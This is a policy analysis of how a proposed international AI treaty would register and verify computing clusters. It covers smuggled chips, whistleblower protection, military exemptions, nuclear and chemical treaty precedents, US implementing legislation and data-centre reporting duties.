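Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in these records. The MIRI draft estimates that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Epoch AI's newer median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an upper bound of 1.6 million.

Epoch AI used two methods to reach its median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000. The largest concerns $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI then assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

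The other route started from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by their yearly sales, then allowed for chips that buyers had imported without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged simulated results from the two routes to get its final estimate.

Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the total for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the agreement between these figures provides less support than independent estimates would.

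Reports of individual deals give some idea of the scale. CNAS (2025) describes a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and quotes a Chinese start-up founder who thought in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Public records show much less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China in trade data for 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly half a percent of the value in the Super Micro case. It found another 56 chips, bought by Chinese universities and research institutes, in procurement records.

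A smuggled chip would violate the MIRI draft only if it were in an undeclared cluster. China could declare such chips, and its authorities are well placed to find them, since selling them is legal there. The United States would have difficulty judging whether the declaration was complete. If China declared 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, American analysts using Epoch AI's range could not tell whether that was all of them or up to 940,000 more were missing. To check the register properly, they would need the Chinese dealers' records.

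### Interviews and whistleblowers

A data centre depends on many people besides AI researchers, including cooling technicians, builders and hardware vendors. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors interview some of these people to spot-check what governments report. Scher and colleagues also rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification of clusters of every size down to the 16-chip threshold, where satellites no longer help.

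Article X protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with their at-risk relatives and associates. It prohibits retaliation through dismissal, threats or imprisonment, and voids any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report. The CTB would run secure reporting channels with an option to stay anonymous. Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and help them travel safely. The IAEA's rules contain no comparable protection, so an informant's protection depends on the laws of the country he or she is accusing.

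Asylum is the strongest of these provisions because it does not rely on the accused government. A state running a secret project is unlikely to protect the person who exposed it. The draft treats retaliation as a separate violation, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Asylum has American precedents. A 1949 law allowed the Central Intelligence Agency to bring up to 100 defectors a year to the United States with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

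The drafters also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as paying their citizens to defect. They expect some people to come forward without payment, because people working on a secret project may also be afraid of superintelligence.

The chance that someone reports the project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87% for a staff of 200 and 18% for a staff of 20. Real chances would vary with the country and with how a government chose the staff. Still, small clusters are likely to produce fewer informants and fewer visible signs.

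### How much computing power could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* grades each detection method at four cluster sizes but does not estimate an overall chance of success. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to do so for Plan A, its scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. It asked how much computing power China could divert if it prepared for a year before the deal and the United States enforced the rules competently.

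A reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the research team's estimate, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of more than 100 million, about twice the present one. One of the researchers points out that this figure does not account for the chance of discovery after the deal begins. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

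*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. They would find the largest sites by their size and power use, and trace the other chips through customer records. According to the essay, a hidden project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That decade depends on two parts of Plan A. Monitored developers would keep adding computing power, so a hidden project would fall further behind, and both governments would tightly restrict improvements in algorithms. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the researchers explained this choice by saying that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. A reader then asked what would stop a secret project from reinventing the restricted algorithms.

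The MIRI draft would keep monitored developers from advancing, so the absolute size of a hidden stock matters more. If the range from 0.1% to 1.4% applied to today's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, between 50,000 and 700,000 could stay hidden. Even 50,000 in a single cluster could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. They would need almost eight months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit Aguirre prefers, while 700,000 would need about 17 days.

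## Military and intelligence clusters

Treaty drafters have to decide whether to cover clusters that belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. If the treaty exempts them, its training limit would not apply to the organisations with the strongest incentive to break it, since a defence ministry that feared a rival's AI would want a stronger model of its own. Including them would require governments to let foreigners check their secret computing, and some may refuse to join.

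A single exempt machine could leave a large gap in the registry. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Under MIRI's assumptions, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over six hours and reach Aguirre's higher limit of 10²⁷ in almost nine months.

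### Four possible rules

| Rule | What the state discloses | What other parties can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | Only what their own intelligence agencies find |
| Declaration without access | That the cluster exists, and its size | Whether declared chips match chips sold, but not what the chips are doing |
| Declaration with restricted or automated checks | Its size, plus readings from meters, cameras or similar devices | Whether there are signs of forbidden training, with less certainty than at a commercial site |
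| Full inspection | The same as for a commercial cluster | The same as for a commercial cluster |

Declaring a cluster's size reveals less than declaring what the cluster is used for. Baker and colleagues point out that information about who owns AI data centres is less directly useful to an adversary than information about how an operator produced a model or an output. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia disclosed much more, declaring their nuclear weapons and letting inspectors visit their bases.

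The proposals differ widely on this scale. The certification scheme by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, so it in effect fully exempts military clusters. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty makes no exception for armed forces but leaves the rules on inspectors' access to a later protocol, so for now it requires only a declaration. The agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to the third rule.

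### Differentiated verification in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft exempts no covered cluster, not even a weapons laboratory's supercomputer. But Article VII would let the CTB use "differentiated verification approaches", depending on how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security during visits.

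Scher and colleagues give two reasons for monitoring some clusters less closely than others. Clusters differ in how much they could contribute to forbidden training, so a data centre that used to train the largest models needs closer monitoring than one that never did. Lighter checks would also make the agreement easier for governments to accept. Some military and intelligence data centres exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents although their work has nothing to do with AI, and their owners may not want any monitoring. Scher and colleagues say the CTB would still have to verify that these sites do no dangerous AI work, and they acknowledge that different treatment could weaken the agreement if states see it as unfair.

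That concern is reasonable, because other rules in the draft would add to the inequality. An operator must switch off a site's chips if the CTB judges that its checks there are inadequate, which is especially likely at a secret site where checks are restricted. But the United States and China can each veto the CTB's decisions, so either could keep its own military cluster running, while France or India could not.

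Restricted checks may also be too weak. Inspectors who stayed outside a data centre, as the INF inspectors stayed outside missile plants, could measure its power, heat and network traffic. The drafters expect these measurements to provide "some clues", but think inspectors would probably need some combination of stronger methods for reasonable assurance, such as cameras, mechanisms on the chips and people inside the building. A defence ministry would most want to avoid these methods. It would be particularly reluctant to install a device that lets an international council disable its chips, because a rival's hackers might learn to use it.

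### Precedents in nuclear and chemical treaties

States without nuclear weapons may use nuclear material for some military purposes, chiefly to power submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972, lets a state withdraw material from inspection during such use. The state must inform the agency, promise not to make explosives from the material, and agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. It must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn classified details of it, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

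This precedent supports declaring clusters without giving inspectors access to them. But it suits uranium better than chips, because inspectors can measure the uranium that comes back. A cluster that returned to civilian use after two years would carry no trace of what its owner had trained on it, and the owner could have copied the model elsewhere.

The US Additional Protocol, which has given the IAEA wider access in the United States since 2009, is a precedent for fully exempting military and intelligence clusters. It excludes any access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" and to the associated places and information, and the United States decides when the exclusion applies. This does little harm to nuclear verification because the NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA is not there to look for them. A limit on AI training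 would bind the United States, however, and the same exclusion would remove China's main reason to accept American declarations. The protocol therefore suggests that American negotiators would ask for a similar exclusion, but it is weaker evidence that one would work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt military sites, but during a challenge inspection the host country can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings to enter. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it kept from inspectors is unrelated to the suspected violation.

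Managed access is closest to full inspection with some restrictions, and it puts the burden of explanation on the host. But negotiators could not copy its list of protective measures, because computers are incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, whereas in a data centre they are what inspectors examine. A version for clusters might let the host cover screens and labels but require it to leave the racks, cables and power meters in view.

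### A weapons laboratory's supercomputer

El Capitan's existence and size are public, so the United States would lose almost nothing by declaring it. Full inspection would be unacceptable, because the programs and data on the machine describe how nuclear weapons behave. For the same reason, the laboratory could not let foreign inspectors re-run a sample of its work.

As a less intrusive check, the MIRI draft would let the CTB restrict a cluster's numerical precision to separate AI from other work. Weapons simulations mostly need 64-bit numbers, while developers train AI models with 16 bits or fewer. If inspectors could be sure that El Capitan's chips ran only 64-bit arithmetic, they would not need to know what the laboratory was simulating.

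Restricting El Capitan to 64-bit arithmetic would not be enough at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The machine is about 16 times slower in 64-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit, so a run of that size would take about four days instead of six hours. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly 12 years, so the restriction would work much better with a high ceiling. It would also prevent the laboratory from running permitted AI models efficiently. Inspectors would need trustworthy hardware to enforce the restriction, since the laboratory could reverse a change in software.

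### An intelligence agency's cluster from ordinary suppliers

Intelligence agencies increasingly get their AI computing from the same companies as everyone else. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan announced in July 2026. CoreWeave, which rents chips to the largest AI developers, will run its cloud platform inside the sealed facilities where the US government keeps classified intelligence. Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle security accreditation and connect the system to the agencies' work.

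Such a cluster may be too small for satellites to find, but the sales of its chips would probably leave records. Fully exempting military and intelligence clusters would make those records much less useful, even for civilian sites, because any government could claim that missing chips were in an exempt cluster. In the earlier example of Varland, inspectors could not account for 256 H100s. With an exemption, Varland could reply that its intelligence service had the chips, and the inspectors would have to close the case.

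Declaration without access would solve that problem. Varland would have to include the 256 chips in a declared military total, and it could not use the same total to explain a second gap. It might keep the addresses secret, since paragraph 14 of the IAEA agreement focuses on quantities. Varland would still lose some secrecy, because the United States and China would receive its advance notice of each chip delivery through the CTB and learn that the service was expanding.

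A declared total would not show how an agency was using its chips. Before the agency moved in, inspectors could examine the hall, check that only slow cables linked the racks, and seal the cables. After that, they would rely on a power meter. An agency that only wants to run existing models could accept slow cables, though the meter might still reveal when its analysts were busiest. Like other bandwidth limits, this arrangement would obstruct a very large training run but not one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

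### A commercial data centre that serves a defence ministry

Some of the largest commercial sites already have a military role. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill 2026) describes a lawsuit against a power plant in Mississippi that supplies Musk's data centres in the Memphis area, where Colossus 2 stands. Cameron Stanley, the US Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, filed a statement supporting the government's motion to dismiss the suit. He said American forces had used a government version of the Grok model to help strike 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war in Iran. He argued that losing the plant would reduce the capacity of Musk's company to train new versions of Grok and so impair national security.

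The department was therefore defending the site's role in training, the activity that a treaty would limit. If officials objected to losing one power plant, they would probably object more strongly to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would prohibit a successor as large as Grok 4.

An exemption for such a site would also be very hard to limit. If serving a defence ministry were enough, a government could exempt Colossus 2 by signing a contract. If the exemption covered only a separate hall with 1% of the site's capacity, that hall could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 25 hours. Baker and colleagues list undeclared clusters inside known data centres as a separate problem from standalone ones, and an exempt hall would be an easy place to put such a cluster.

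Exempting all military land would create another gap, because it would also exempt commercial data centres built there. In November 2026 the US Army invited developers to lease land at nine bases for such centres (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The Army will consider only proposals that include a power plant. A site with its own generators might not appear in a utility's records, so inspectors would lose one way of checking its size.

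*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by contrast, advises governments not to put AI data centres at sensitive military facilities, because inspections there are more likely to leak secrets. There is some precedent for inspections at such bases. International inspectors monitored the destruction of chemical weapons stored at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, one of the Army's nine sites, until 2010. They were able to concentrate on the area where the weapons were, and a treaty on clusters could likewise require a data centre on a base to be fenced off and have its own entrance.

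The most workable rule for sites shared by military and commercial customers is probably to divide each site. The operator would reserve some chips for classified work, put them on their own meter and network, and declare how many there are. Inspectors would make only restricted checks of those chips but would fully inspect the rest of the site. The drawback is that operators could no longer move spare capacity between military and commercial customers.

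### What is publicly known about military AI compute

Neither the United States nor China publishes a total for its military AI chips. The American evidence comes from separate announcements, most of which describe plans or purchases rather than capacity in use.

In July 2026 Nvidia donated a DGX GB300 system to the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school*, calls it the first system of its kind in the US military. Like the Nvidia rack among the MIRI draft's examples, it has 72 chips, or roughly 180 H100-equivalents. The Pentagon would probably not have treated one such rack as a milestone if it already owned many, but the announcement concerns a single product and gives no information about classified purchases.

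Stanley's court statement allows a rough estimate of classified use. He said that users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, process nearly two billion tokens (fragments of words) a day on the top-secret network. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so:

chips needed = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens per day ÷ useful operations per chip per day

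If a model uses a trillion parameters per token, a figure chosen only for illustration, the daily work is about 4 × 10²¹ operations. That would occupy 47 H100s at half their peak speed, or about 470 at 5%, which may be more realistic for answering users' requests. Busy hours and other classified systems would raise the number, but the estimate still suggests a cluster of hundreds or perhaps thousands of chips, far smaller than the leading commercial sites.

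The military relies on commercial developers for its AI models. In September 2026, the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A defense ministry that runs models trained elsewhere needs far less computing power than one that trains its own, which makes a limit on the size of military clusters easier to accept. That could change if a treaty stopped commercial developers from training better models.

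Demand for military and intelligence computing is likely to grow. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told every national security agency to adopt AI faster. However, Lackey (2026), whose company sells AI software to the military, complains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that an emergency budget request later that month had no dedicated money for such software. Myers (2026) reports in *The Army wants to build a better data center* that the Army is going ahead with data centres after receiving 200 proposals from industry.

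A plan at Argonne, a civilian laboratory, gives an idea of what a government could build. Argonne belongs to the US Energy Department, which also owns the weapons laboratories. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, describes a proposed centre with 100,000 GPUs, financed largely by private investors. With chips like those at Colossus 2, it would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times the capacity of El Capitan.

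There is much less public evidence about China's military computing. Estimates of chip smuggling do not show how many of the chips the armed forces use. China can already learn much about American military computing from court filings, contract announcements and the press, so the United States would probably learn more than China if both had to declare their military clusters. Chinese negotiators might ask for something in return.

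Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but could appear as governments recognise the military importance of superintelligence. They advise governments not to build secret data centres in the meantime. If they are right, there would be few secret clusters to bring under an early treaty's rules, and the treaty would mainly need to prevent new ones.

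The two governments have begun to discuss military AI, but not its computing power. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither side has explained how this will work. A government could honour the understanding while keeping any number of undeclared chips.

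## National laws that would make private operators report

Companies own most of the large clusters, but a treaty binds the states that sign it. A government can order its army or a weapons laboratory to count its chips, but it needs a law to make a company do so. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out, unless the treaty was written to apply directly. If the United States ratified the MIRI draft without passing such a law, it would have to give the CTB a register within 120 days, yet the owner of Colossus 2 could decline to supply its entry.

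Scher and colleagues count mandatory reporting and domestic law enforcement among the ways in which parties would locate existing chips. Both need implementing legislation. The closest American precedent is the U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. A law on clusters would have to settle the same points:

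| Point to settle | The 1998 Act | A law on clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone in the United States who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a listed chemical | The owner, the host or the user of the chips, or all three |
| Threshold | The Convention's lists of chemicals, with exemptions for weak mixtures | More than 16 H100-equivalents under the MIRI draft |
| Deadline | Left to regulations | Early enough for a first register in 120 days and updates every 90 |
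| Penalties | Up to $5,000 for a reporting offence, $25,000 a day for obstructing an inspection, and a year in prison for either | Enough to deter the owner of a site that cost billions |
| Inspectors' right of entry | With the owner's consent or a warrant | The same, plus a basis for inspectors who stay all year |
| Trade secrets | No release under freedom-of-information law; up to five years in prison for leaking | The same, extended to code and model parameters |
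| National authority | The State Department | An office that collects the entries and passes them to the CTB |

The fines would need the most revision. A company that kept inspectors out of Colossus 2 for a year would owe about $9 million at the 1998 rate, or 0.03% of the site's cost. The threat of prison would probably worry its executives more.

### How long the chemical weapons law took

The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997. Congress passed the Act on 21 October 1998. An executive order of 25 June 1999 let the Commerce Department write rules for industry and obtain warrants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The department issued those rules at the end of December 1999, 32 months after ratification.

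On the same schedule, the United States would submit its first register of clusters more than two years late. If the world's computing capacity kept tripling every year, it would by then be about 19 times its size at ratification. Negotiators could avoid the delay by bringing the treaty into force only after the United States and China had both passed their national laws.

### When an owner refuses an inspection

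Under the 1998 Act, the government first asks the owner for consent to an inspection, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials must ask a judge for a warrant. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which officials can get without suspecting the owner of wrongdoing. The judge must issue it promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the site is one that must report and that the Convention's procedures for choosing sites were followed.

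For a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant by showing a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. It must also give the judge the evidence supplied by the state that requested the inspection. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection. That offence is compatible with the right to refuse consent if it applies only after a judge has signed the warrant.

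This procedure would work well for declared clusters and less well for hidden ones. In the earlier Varland example, sales records showed that a buyer had received servers missing from the register. Those records might persuade an American judge, but an unusually high electricity bill at a factory probably would not. If the tip came from Chinese intelligence, China would have to let an American court see some of its evidence. The MIRI draft also allows only 24 hours between the Council's decision and the inspectors' entry.

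The Act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every international team. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not go with the team, presumably so that owners need not fear unrelated penalties. The President can reject individual inspectors, and no court may review the decision.

### The exemptions Congress added

A company does not have to report mixtures with less than 10% of a chemical on the Convention's second list, or less than 80% of one on the third, or admit routine inspectors for them. Certain by-products in waste streams are also exempt. These rules depend on concentration, so even a very large tank of a weak mixture is exempt. A similar rule for data centres, such as one exempting halls where AI chips made up under 10% of the processors, could leave thousands of AI chips undeclared. An exemption for clusters should therefore depend on the number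 of chips.

Section 307 of the Act goes further and lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, a veto the Convention does not give host governments. Congress also banned sending samples abroad for analysis. If a US law on compute clusters included a clause like section 307, China would have to assume that the United States could close any data centre to inspectors, and would probably pass a similar clause itself.

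Unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it, inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data. This limit works for chemical plants, where inspectors mainly need to see equipment and materials. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would read the code and data for medium-sized training runs, so a national law with the same limit would work only if the treaty explicitly required that access.

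### Warrants, compensation and the treaty power

The warrant rules follow from the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects, although a neutral plan for choosing sites can justify the warrant. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms. Data centres have no history of close regulation, so Congress could not count on the exception.

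It is harder for a law to provide for resident inspectors than for visits. A warrant under the 1998 Act has start and end dates, and most chemical plants can receive only one routine inspection a year. Nuclear power plant operators accept resident inspectors under their operating licences, and Congress could require a similar licence for every covered cluster. This would depart from the 1998 Act, which forbids the government to require anyone to waive a constitutional right in return for a contract or other benefit.

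The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Under the MIRI draft, an owner with 48 H100s, worth about $1.5 million at 2025 prices, would have to move them to a larger facility but could still use them remotely. A court might treat that as ordinary regulation or as a taking, and would be more likely to find a taking if the government switched the chips off. Owners could also bring claims over resident inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a right for union organisers to enter farms was a taking, but said that the government may generally require access for inspections as a condition of a permit, which is another argument for licensing.

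Leaks could cost the government more than moving chips. The 1998 Act lets a company sue the United States if an international inspector takes its secrets. Once the company has made a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. The United States must also impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose actions made it liable. Under a similar law for AI, the government would in effect be insuring the parameters of models worth billions of dollars, and could find it very hard to prove that a Chinese inspector had not copied them.

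The last constitutional question is whether Congress may regulate every cluster that the treaty covers. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to pass laws that carry out a treaty even on matters normally left to the states. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, challenged that power after prosecutors charged her under the 1998 Act for spreading chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court threw out her conviction by reading the Act narrowly. Three justices would have held that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

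Congress has a stronger legal basis for regulating most clusters than for regulating the local crime in Bond, because cluster owners buy chips and sell services across state lines, and Congress can regulate interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. A challenge would most likely come from a small owner, such as a college that keeps 24 chips for its own use, which is another disadvantage of a low threshold.

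### The American cluster rule that never took effect

The United States nearly created a national registry of very large computing clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone with a "large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024, covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.

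That capacity equals about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit, and the rule did not specify which precision to use. The 16-bit figure was about the size of the largest cluster at the time. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or for training runs. A cluster just too small to report could have broken the MIRI ceiling within hours but would have needed months to reach Aguirre's, so the rule could have helped enforce only a training limit as high as Aguirre's.

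Companies would have notified the department every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire within six months. Such advance notice would give inspectors time to prepare, but the MIRI draft does not require it. After each notification, the department would have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The required topics all concerned AI models, such as their security and test results, even though the order demanded each cluster's location and capacity. Officials would have had to add questions to get that information.

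The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness for national defence. The Act lets officials demand reports and inspect premises, but prohibits them from disclosing what companies submit unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The 1998 Act expressly allows officials to pass companies' data to the international inspectorate and to other parties, and a registry would need a similar provision.

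The department had not finalized the rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked the order on which the rule was based. A treaty partner would have good reason to insist on a statute, since a president cannot repeal one alone.

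Export rules have not created a reporting requirement either. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have let data centre companies in most countries exceed a cap on American chips if they accepted strict reporting, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration rescinded it that spring. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports to every country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The draft would have tied licences to the buyer's planned computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

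### Reporting duties in 2025 and 2026

Concern about electricity has since led to more reporting by data centres than concern about AI has. In March 2026 the EIA (2026), the US government's energy statistics agency, began a voluntary pilot survey of 196 data centre companies in three regions. In April, after a request from two senators, it announced plans for a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The senators argued that a 1974 law already allows the agency to demand data from major energy users.

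The EIA proposed the survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that about 1,400 respondents would file every year for data centres of 1 MW or more. One megawatt corresponds to roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, a hundredth of the Commerce threshold. The survey would start in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). The same report describes a bill, passed by Congress on 1 December, that would add computing sites to an existing EIA form. It also describes a list on which utilities must enter customers that use 50 MW or more.

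Two other bills would go further on disclosure. One would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The other, the Data Center Oversight Act, would make operators disclose who owns each site, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Edwards's *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (2026). At the maximum fine, a year of noncompliance at Colossus 2 would cost its owner about 1% of the site's price.

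US state laws mostly cover AI models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It also proposes a federal law requiring outside tests of models above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act makes developers notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the EU's energy efficiency rules require yearly reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment.

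In China, developers register public AI services with the internet regulator, and officials review the energy use of large building projects before construction. So the government already has some of the information it would need, but other countries cannot see it.

| Duty | What it would give a registry | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule of 2024 (never final) | Warning of the very largest clusters, up to six months ahead | Every smaller cluster, and permission to share the data |
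| EIA survey (proposed) | Sites of 1 MW or more and their energy use | Serial numbers, network links and training runs |
| Utilities' list of large customers | An independent check on sites of 50 MW or more | What the electricity is used for |
| Data Center Oversight Act (bill) | Owners of existing and planned sites | The chips inside |
| State laws and the EU AI Act | Names of the leading developers | Where they train their models |
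| EU energy rules | Location and power of medium-sized and large sites | Chip counts, and sites used only for defence |

None of these duties would produce the register that the MIRI draft requires, but the energy surveys would give a new national authority a list of addresses to start from. The authority would still have to find the thousands of clusters that use less than 1 MW. IFP argues that agreements on AI can work only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. Its 23 recommendations to the US government include tracking sales of American chips and searching for foreign clusters, but none is devoted to making American operators report their own clusters.

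### A cluster with three companies

The companies that own, house and use a cluster's chips are often different, and a badly drafted law could leave it unclear which of them has to report. For example, an American finance company might own 120,000 H100s, a second American company might house them in Ohio, and an AI developer in Singapore might rent them all.

Under the Commerce proposal, the finance company would have reported because it acquired the cluster. The host might have had to report as well, if housing someone else's chips counts as "coming into possession" of them, and officials could then have counted the cluster twice. The developer would not have had to report, since the rule covered only American companies and people in the United States. It could have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days, and the rule would not have required anyone to report the run. (A separate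 proposal under the same order would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.)

An energy survey would go to the host, which runs the building but may not know what its customers' chips are doing. The host could admit inspectors on its own authority, because the 1998 Act requires consent only from whoever owns or runs the premises. The inspectors could then examine the finance company's chips and the developer's data without the consent of either.

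A law on clusters should probably make the host file the declaration, because only the host can count all the servers in the building, including those of small customers that exceed the threshold only when added together. The owner would tell the host the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and whoever rents out the chips would record each customer's name and training runs. The national authority could check these reports against the building's power meter readings. A cluster of 120,000 H100s needs about 188 MW by the method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, so an owner that declared only 60,000 of them would have to explain why they drew twice the expected power.

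American guidance from 2025 is a partial precedent for asking about the customer. It warns that a seller may need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the seller knows that the centre will train models for a company based in China, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The guidance concerns military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction. A law on clusters would need to cover every customer and require the company renting out the chips to identify each one.

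If a finance company had its chips in Ohio, the United States would declare the cluster. Singapore would have nothing to declare, even if the finished model went there. If the company put its chips in Singapore instead, American law could still require it to report them, but inspectors would need Singapore's permission to enter the building.

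## Clusters in states outside the treaty

A registry contains only what the parties to a treaty declare. A state that has not joined has no duty to submit a register, admit inspectors or limit training on its territory. It could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days with only 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, while the next developer would take a couple of years to catch up if both countries stopped.

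The nuclear precedent is discouraging. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. The NPT forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping other states acquire such weapons. Article I of the MIRI draft goes further and obliges parties to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to stop dangerous AI development in non-party states.

### Trade, rental and surveillance

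Only parties could own AI chips in dangerous quantities, or the factories that make them. The draft's trade rules are meant to keep both away from everyone else:

| Item | Sale to a party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, and tracked | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the Executive Council must agree | Presumed denied |
| Other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology | Unrestricted | Only with the CTB's authorisation and tracking |
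| Computing time on monitored chips | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. Otherwise, a state could join, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then leave. The Council would therefore consider the risk of withdrawal before approving each sale.

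The rule on other chips is broad. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre technology since about 2011, and the processors in ordinary phones and laptops are at least that advanced. Read literally, the draft would make phone factories in a non-party state depend on the CTB for parts. The closest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports, including semiconductors, to the communist bloc during the Cold War. Under the MIRI draft, China would help enforce such controls.

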